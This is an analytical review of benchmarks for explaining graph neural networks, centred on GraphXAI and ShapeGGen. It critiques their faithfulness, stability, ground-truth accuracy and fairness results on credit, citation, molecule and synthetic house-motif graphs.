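The experiments used nine datasets: the three credit and bail graphs from the NIFTY paper, five graphs of scientific publications (Cora, PubMed, Citeseer, Ogbn-arxiv and Ogbn-mag), and MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 molecules. Every mask kept the top 25% of features or edges. The networks were GraphSAGE models, except on MUTAG, where Agarwal and colleagues used a GCN. These are the results on the recidivism graph:

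| Method | Unfaithfulness | Instability | Counterfactual mismatch | Group mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.312 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.144 |
| Random edges | 0.040 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.046 |
| VanillaGrad | 0.233 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.114 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.104 | 0.139 |
| GraphLIME | 0.191 | 0.264 | 0.072 | 0.107 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.128 | 0.226 | 0.223 | 0.130 |
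| GraphMASK | 0.053 | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.060 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.042 | 0.374 | 0.364 | 0.051 |
| PGExplainer | 0.056 | 0.371 | 0.355 | 0.064 |

No method did well on all four measures across the datasets. GraphMASK came closest, scoring best on every measure for the credit defaulter graph. But on Ogbn-arxiv it was the most stable method (0.125) and the least faithful (0.586).

Unfaithfulness and group mismatch had a correlation of 0.87, largely because both measures depend by definition on how much erasing changes the predictions, as the corrected form of Theorem 8 shows. Instability and counterfactual mismatch had a correlation of 0.85, and they too are nearly the same calculation, applied to different alterations of the node.

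Agarwal and colleagues write that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness "on most datasets", but in their tables this is true of only two of the nine, recidivism and MUTAG. GraphMASK had the lowest on the two credit graphs, and GraphLIME on all five publication graphs. Random edges do have the lowest average over the nine datasets, but without MUTAG, GNNExplainer's average is very slightly lower (0.0686 against 0.0691). The average is also a poor guide because one dataset, Ogbn-arxiv, accounts for more than three quarters of the total for both methods.

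Each explainer is more fairly compared with random masks of the same kind, features or edges, because erasing three quarters of a node's features usually does more damage than erasing three quarters of its edges. GraphLIME beat random features on all eight node-classification graphs, most clearly on Ogbn-arxiv (0.260 against 0.529, where lower is better). VanillaGrad was usually only a little better than random features. PGExplainer beat random edges on Ogbn-arxiv but did far worse than they did on Cora (0.112 against 0.004).

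GNNExplainer's explanations were almost indistinguishable from randomly chosen edges. Its unfaithfulness was within 0.003 of the random baseline's on all eight graphs. Its instability on the credit and bail graphs was 0.374 to 0.377. Two independent random masks that each mark a quarter of the edges would be expected to differ in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of entries, so GNNExplainer's masks before and after a small change to the input apparently had no more in common than chance would produce.

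### What a low unfaithfulness score means

The success of random edges may reflect the test more than the explainers. Defendants in the recidivism graph have about 34 neighbours on average, all chosen for their similarity. GraphSAGE usually averages over neighbours, and the average of eight or nine random ones will be close to the average of all 34. Many different masks can therefore reproduce the prediction, so a low score is no evidence that an explainer found the edges that mattered most.

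On Cora and PubMed, the test is even less informative for most methods. Random features, random edges, VanillaGrad and GraphLIME all scored between 0.001 and 0.004, so erasing with any of their masks hardly changed the predictions. Erasing leaves the neighbours' features in place, which may be enough for the network to classify a paper. On Ogbn-mag, all nine methods scored 0.001 or 0.002.

Erasing can also produce graphs unlike any the network was trained on, so a change in the prediction may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of important information. *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes this problem as especially serious for graphs because edges are discrete. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. They took explanations known to be right, damaged them by dropping correct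 edges and adding irrelevant ones, and checked whether the usual score got worse as the damage increased. The score was the fall in the predicted probability when the network is given only the explanation, so its correlation with the damage should be close to +1. For a GCN, the correlation was 0.82 on one artificial dataset but −0.21 on another, and −0.28 on MUTAG, where the right explanation can consist of just two edges.

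To fix this, they keep the explanation and repeatedly erase a random sample of only about 10% of the other edges, so that the graph still looks normal. This raised the correlation to at least 0.99 in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network. In the eighth, a GIN on an artificial dataset called Tree-Grid, both scores ranked explanations almost exactly backwards. Agarwal and colleagues used the harsher kind of erasing, but they kept a quarter of the edges, so they probably disturbed the graphs less than Zheng and colleagues did with two-edge explanations.

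Even "erase" is ambiguous, because it can mean deleting an edge from the graph or keeping the edge and setting its message to zero. With the mask that keeps only Ana's edge to David, deleting the other two edges gives her a score of 7.5, and she is approved. If Beth and Carla instead remain as neighbours who send zeros, the neighbour average is 7/3, so her score is 5.17 and she is refused.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, showed that the two ways of removing an edge give identical results in networks that simply add up messages, but can differ in networks that average them, rescale them by the number of neighbours or use attention. They ranked edges with two versions of Integrated Gradients, one built for each way of removing edges, and measured how much the output changed when they removed the top-ranked edges. In nine of eleven combinations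 of dataset and network, each version scored better under the removal method it was built for. A comparison of explainers can therefore favour one built for the same removal method that the evaluator uses.

### Why GNNExplainer's edges look random

He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, cite the result on random edges as a reason to study explainers theoretically. They show that GNNExplainer largely follows the sign of the gradient. Gradient descent pushes an edge's weight towards 1 if raising it always makes the predicted class more likely, and towards 0 if raising it always makes the class less likely. How strongly the edge affects the prediction has little influence on its final weight.

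On a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, GNNExplainer's masks had a similarity of 0.998 (where 1 is identical) to a rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient. With a four-layer network on another artificial task, the similarity was 0.85. The theory that predicts this match mostly covers linear networks, and only one edge at a time. Its main assumption, that an edge's gradient never changes sign as its weight varies, held for most edges when classifying nodes but failed for almost all edges when classifying whole graphs.

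This could explain the results on the credit and bail graphs. If all the edges that support a prediction get weights close to 1, which of them rank in the top quarter depends on tiny differences. Di Mauro and colleagues likewise found that running GNNExplainer again on the same graph often gave a ranking weakly correlated with the first.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on ten tasks with about two million explanations, again without known right answers. They removed edges one at a time, starting with the one an explainer scored highest, and counted how often the prediction weakened more than it did when they removed edges in random order. A score of 0.5 is what random scores would be expected to get. These are the averages for classifying nodes:

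| Explainer | Edges | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 |

GNNExplainer's feature scores were good, but its edge scores were again close to random, which supports the earlier finding with a different test. GraphMask scored 0.43, but it was not necessarily worse than random, because ties count as failures.

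The strong results for Integrated Gradients contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found it barely better than random features on the recidivism graph and worse than random on the credit defaulter graph. One likely reason is that Nerini and colleagues replaced features with those of a typical node from another class instead of setting them to zero. This change is more realistic and also affects features that are already zero. For most tasks, they recommend Input×Gradient, which multiplies each slope by the input's value, because it was nearly as good as Integrated Gradients and often much faster. Their study left out GraphLIME and PGExplainer, and their code is proprietary.

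### Attacks that change only the explanation

Random noise is a mild test of stability. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, used a harsher one, an attack that adds or removes a few edges to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the network's prediction the same. The attack assumes full knowledge of the network and the explainer. They designed it against PGExplainer, but the altered graphs also changed the explanations from GNNExplainer, GradCAM and SubgraphX. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, obtained similar results with an attacker who knows much less about the explainer. Even without an attacker, *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a comparison of eleven perturbation-based explainers, lists stability to noise as a critical weakness.

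If a bank had to justify its refusals, someone who could alter a few edges might be able to hide the real reason for one of them. But a changed explanation can still be correct. If Ana's edge to Carla is replaced by one to another applicant with an income of 2, her score and her refusal stay the same, and a correct explanation should now mark the new edge. Li, Geisler and colleagues assume that small changes which preserve the prediction also preserve the network's reasons for it. That is plausible for most such changes, but an attack searches for exceptions, and we could tell which of the two masks is wrong only if we knew the right explanation.

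## What do explainers get wrong when the right explanation is known?

Researchers can check an explainer's mask directly against ground-truth explanations from chemistry or artificial graphs. In 2021, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer warned in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that such checks can mislead. If a GNN has learned another way to predict the correct labels, a faithful explainer's mask will differ from the ground truth and score badly.

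### Other routes to the right label

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that a network can label every graph in a common artificial set correctly without recognising the planted shape that is supposed to be the explanation. Each graph contains either a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a ring of five nodes, and the network has to tell which. A house has six edges and a ring has five, so nodes have 2.08 neighbours on average in the graphs with a house and exactly 2 in the others. The network can use this average to tell the graphs apart.

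Fontanesi and colleagues trained networks of three designs, and all of them classified every graph correctly. With a GIN, Integrated Gradients scored a perfect 1.0 for picking out the planted shape, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With an echo state network, whose internal weights stay untrained, it scored 0.78. When they instead treated the nodes with more than three neighbours as the right explanation, the score rose to 1.0 for the echo state network and fell to 0.41 for the GIN. Integrated Gradients had probably explained both networks well, and the 0.78 came from a wrong assumption about what the echo state network had learned. Three of the four datasets they tested allowed this second way of classifying the graphs.

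A network can also assign a label by default. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes one that learned to recognise houses and labelled everything else a ring. Because it identifies a ring by the absence of a house, a faithful explainer need not mark the ring. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises two further problems that Faber and colleagues raised. If part of a shape is enough to identify it, an explainer shouldn't be expected to mark the whole shape. And if the correct explanation always lies close to the node being explained, an explainer can score well by marking the nearest neighbours, whatever the network does.

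### How ShapeGGen builds a graph

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal and colleagues set out to avoid three such problems: labels with several valid explanations, networks too weak to have learned the intended rule, and explanations that a trivial method can find. Their generator, ShapeGGen, works in six steps:

1. It makes many copies of a motif, such as a house or a triangle.
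2. It grows each copy into a subgraph by attaching new nodes to the motif, mostly to the nodes that already have many edges.
3. It links randomly chosen pairs of subgraphs, and rejects any edge that would put too many motifs next to one node.
4. It labels each node with the number of motifs next to it, minus one. A motif counts if at least one of its nodes is a neighbour. With two classes, a node next to one motif is in class 0 and a node next to two is in class 1.
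5. It generates features. Some are informative, meaning that their values depend on the node's label, and the rest are noise. One further feature stands for a sensitive attribute.
6. It derives the ground-truth masks. The node mask marks every motif node within three steps, the reach of a three-layer GNN. The edge mask marks the edges between those nodes, and the feature mask marks the informative features.

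Agarwal and colleagues used four main versions:

| Graph | Motif | Homophily setting | Chance of flipping the sensitive feature | Nodes in class 0 and class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-Base | house | 1 | 0.5 | 4,382 and 8,768 |
| SG-Heterophilic | house | −1 | 0.5 | 4,382 and 8,768 |
| SG-SmallEx | triangle | 1 | 0.5 | 7,777 and 7,728 |
| SG-Unfair | house | 1 | 0.75 | 4,382 and 8,768 |

The homophily setting changes the noise features but not the edges. A positive value makes these features similar for linked nodes with the same label, and a negative value makes them different. For the sensitive feature, ShapeGGen copies the node's label and then flips the copy with the stated probability. A probability of 0.5 makes the feature unrelated to the label, and 0.75 makes it the opposite of the label for three quarters of the nodes.

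ShapeGGen's construction does not rule out all of the known pitfalls, although Agarwal and colleagues write that it "ensures" that its explanations avoid them. The informative features depend on the label, so a network could use them to predict the label without detecting motifs. A node with only one edge can touch only one motif, so it is always in class 0, and a network could learn this without learning to detect a house. A network could also predict class 0 by default and check only for signs of a second motif.

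ShapeGGen is part of GraphXAI, a software library that also contains sets of molecules with known explanations, the credit and bail graphs from the NIFTY paper, eight explainers, and tools for scoring and drawing their explanations.

### Scoring a mask against the truth

Agarwal and colleagues define accuracy as the Jaccard index, the overlap between the explainer's mask and the true one:

accuracy = correct marks / (correct marks + wrong marks + missed items).

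Suppose the correct explanation is a house-shaped group of five nodes, and an explainer marks three of them and two other nodes. It has three correct marks, two wrong ones and two misses, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43. If a prediction has several valid explanations, the explainer is scored against the one it matches best.

They also changed the measure of unfaithfulness to

1 − exp(−KL( f(S) ‖ f(S′) )),

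where f again gives the network's predicted probabilities, S is the node's surroundings and S′ is what the mask leaves of them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p · log(p/q), with p the probability before erasing and q the probability after. If erasing lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.9 to 0.6, KL is 0.23 and unfaithfulness is 0.20. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, unfaithfulness is 0.83. An explainer can do well on this score and badly on accuracy, or the reverse.

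### Results on houses

The main test used a three-layer GIN on SG-Base, and each mask kept the top 25% of nodes. Instability here is the largest cosine distance between a node's mask and the masks for slightly altered copies of that node.

| Explainer | Accuracy (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.920 |
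| VanillaGrad | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.806 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.263 |
| GuidedBP | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.432 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.727 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.431 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 | 0.984 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.217 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.745 |

SubgraphX was the most accurate and most faithful explainer. It searches for a connected piece of the graph that influences the prediction, which suits a test where the correct explanations are connected shapes. PGExplainer was the most stable, although its accuracy and faithfulness were ordinary.

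Three explainers, including GNNExplainer, were less accurate than random nodes. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with a GCN, every explainer beat random nodes, but mainly because the accuracy of random nodes had fallen from 0.148 to 0.075. GNNExplainer's accuracy was almost the same in both tests (0.102 and 0.103). Changing the network should make little difference to the accuracy of random masks, since neither the masks nor the correct explanations depend on it. The random masks in the GCN test also had an instability of 1.55, but the cosine distance between masks made of 0s and 1s cannot exceed 1. These masks must have included negative numbers, so the comparison with random nodes in that test is unreliable.

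The ground truth is also questionable. A node's label depends only on the motifs next to it, but the ground-truth mask includes motifs up to three steps away. Suppose a node touches two house motifs and four more lie within three steps. An explainer that marks only the ten nodes of the two relevant houses scores 10/30, or 0.33, because the mask has thirty nodes. Low accuracy on SG-Base may therefore mean that an explainer left out houses that had no effect on the label.

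For edge masks, the most accurate explainer was the least faithful:

| Explainer | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.135 | 0.419 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.548 |

SubgraphX found twice as many of the right edges as random selection by this measure, yet keeping only its edges changed the network's predictions more than keeping random ones. PGExplainer was the most faithful method, although it was less accurate than random selection. The network may rely on edges outside the houses, or erasing most edges may produce graphs so unfamiliar that its predictions mean little. These scores can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

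Feature masks were uninformative, with unfaithfulness between 0.015 and 0.017 for every method, including random choice. These scores more likely mean that erasing features hardly affects this network than that the explanations are "highly faithful", as Agarwal and colleagues call them.

### Results on molecules

In the molecule sets, a chemical group determines the label. For the Benzene set, the network has to recognise molecules with a benzene ring, and the ring's atoms are the explanation. A positive molecule in the Fluoride-Carbonyl set contains both fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen). For MUTAG, where the question is whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 1,768 of 4,337 molecules whose labels agree with the presence or absence of known harmful groups. This table gives accuracy and then unfaithfulness:

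| Explainer | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.044 / 0.590 | 0.108 / 0.513 | 0.087 / 0.440 |
| VanillaGrad | 0.022 / 0.598 | 0.122 / 0.262 | 0.132 / 0.210 |
| GradCAM | 0.085 / 0.672 | 0.291 / 0.551 | 0.005 / 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.049 / 0.443 | 0.044 / 0.182 | 0.091 / 0.174 |
| SubgraphX | 0.039 / 0.611 | 0.371 / 0.513 | 0.008 / 0.466 |

No explainer was reliable on all three datasets. SubgraphX was the best at finding benzene rings but almost never found the fluoride and carbonyl groups.

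The highest accuracy on MUTAG was GradCAM's 0.085. Every mask must keep 25% of the atoms, which limits the possible score. A MUTAG molecule has 29 atoms on average, so a mask marks about seven. If the true explanation is a single nitro group (NO₂), which has three atoms, even a mask that contains the whole group scores only 3/7, or about 0.43. That is still about five times GradCAM's score, so the 25% rule explains only part of the low accuracy.

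On Benzene, Integrated Gradients was the most faithful explainer but the least accurate, scoring below even random. SubgraphX was the most accurate but no more faithful than random. Faber and colleagues' warning applies here. The network may recognise benzene from only a few atoms or from something that tends to occur with the ring, in which case Integrated Gradients could describe the network best despite its low accuracy.

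### Do homophily and larger motifs make explanations worse?

Agarwal and colleagues report that explanations were 55.98% more faithful on SG-Base than on SG-Heterophilic. The two graphs have the same settings except for homophily, so the comparison between datasets is fair. But each graph needs its own trained network, and GNNs often predict less well when linked nodes are unlike each other. They don't give the networks' accuracy, so a weaker network on SG-Heterophilic may explain part of the gap, which is one of the problems ShapeGGen was meant to avoid.

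They also report that explanations were 59.98% less unfaithful for triangles than for houses, and conclude that explainers fail when the true explanation is large. This comparison is less controlled, because the two graphs differ in more than the size of the true explanation. The triangle graph has two classes of equal size, while two thirds of the nodes in the house graph are in class 1. The setting for how strongly the features separate the classes also differs (0.5 for triangles and 0.6 for houses).

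The 25% rule also favours triangles. On average, a house makes up five of the eleven nodes in its subgraph, or 45%, and a triangle makes up three of twelve, or 25%. If the surroundings of a typical node have the same mix, a mask can include all the triangle nodes but only about half of the house nodes, so even a perfect explainer would have to leave out more of the correct explanation on the house graph.

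Agarwal and colleagues give an average unfaithfulness of 0.7476 for the large motifs in both the preprint and the journal version, but this doesn't match the individual scores. The eight node-mask scores in the table above, which are for the large-motif graph (SG-Base), average 0.479. With a GCN the average is 0.585. Every individual score in both tests is below 0.7476, including those of the random baselines. If 0.7476 and the 59.98% reduction are both correct, the average for triangles was about 0.30, which is 38% lower than 0.479. The effect may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

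### Can explainers reveal bias?

To test fairness, Agarwal and colleagues reused the counterfactual mismatch, which measures how much a node's explanation changes when its sensitive feature is flipped. They expected explanations to stay the same on SG-Base, where the feature is unrelated to the label, and to change on SG-Unfair. They report the opposite, with large changes on SG-Base for most explainers and small changes on SG-Unfair, and conclude that explainers do not preserve counterfactual fairness.

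The first half of this claim conflicts with the paper's table for SG-Base. Seven of the eight explainers had a mismatch of 0.241 or less, with GradCAM and PGExplainer at about 0.01. Only PGMExplainer had a high mismatch, at 0.791, close to the 0.763 for random masks.

The second half depends on whether the network uses the sensitive feature. If it doesn't, its explanations should change little when the feature is flipped. On SG-Unfair, as on SG-Base, the labels come from counting motifs, and ShapeGGen adds the sensitive feature afterwards, so flipping the feature never changes the correct label. A network that has learned to count motifs can therefore ignore the feature. Testing whether flipping the feature changes the networks' predictions would help to show whether they rely on it, but Agarwal and colleagues report no such test for SG-Unfair.

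The masks are also poorly suited to the question. Only four of the eight explainers can mark features, so comparing all eight requires masks that mark nodes. These masks can't show whether a network uses gender, because gender is a feature. A network could rely heavily on Ana's gender, but if the same neighbours remained the most important, her node mask would not change.

Agarwal and colleagues single out PGMExplainer as the best at preserving counterfactual fairness on the strongly biased graph because its explanations changed the most. But on SG-Base, where its explanations should have stayed the same, they changed about as much as random masks did. A method that gives a different answer every time would pass this test without detecting any bias. The caption of the figure with these results describes explanations on the strongly biased graph as sensitive to the flip, while the text describes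 them as insensitive.

### Later work with ShapeGGen and GraphXAI

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, May 2026) proposed a common set of ten measures, called AIM, and compared it with the measures in 19 earlier works, including GraphXAI. According to the paper, GraphXAI tests whether the marked parts of a graph are enough to reproduce a prediction, but does not correct for the unfamiliar graphs that result from erasing parts. It also does not test whether the marked parts are necessary for the prediction, or whether explanations stay the same when random starting conditions change.

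AIM includes all of these. It also covers explanations of what a network has learned overall. It can compare networks that supply their own explanations, whereas GraphXAI compares several explainers on one trained network at a time. Proszewska and Siddharth still use accuracy against ground truth to measure quality directly, but they put more weight on the other measures because real data often have no complete ground truth. None of the ten measures concerns fairness, so a bank that used AIM would still need something like GraphXAI's fairness scores, with their faults corrected.

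Other researchers have used ShapeGGen mainly as a source of data. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes graphs built around triangles and pentagons, with settings for how likely motifs are to be connected, how many there are, and how large their subgraphs are. The experiments vary one setting at a time, a control that the original comparison of triangles and houses lacked. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents a version of Integrated Gradients designed for graphs and compares it with the ordinary one on four ShapeGGen datasets.

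*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests on MUTAG, Benzene and two carbonyl sets, all of which GraphXAI also contains. The usual practice is to train one GNN and run the explainer on it ten times. Here the researchers also trained ten GNNs, because they had noticed that some trained networks were much more robust than others. In the original results, Agarwal and colleagues averaged over test samples, so their small margins of error on SG-Base (0.324 ± 0.004 for SubgraphX's accuracy) don't measure how much the scores would change if they trained the network again.

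GraphXAI has not settled how to test explainers. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (September 2026), which cites the GraphXAI paper, ends by calling for more standardised benchmarks. Development of the library had also slowed by late October 2024, when Ecosyste.ms' *GraphXAI* page listed five open issues and showed that the library had last been updated that May.
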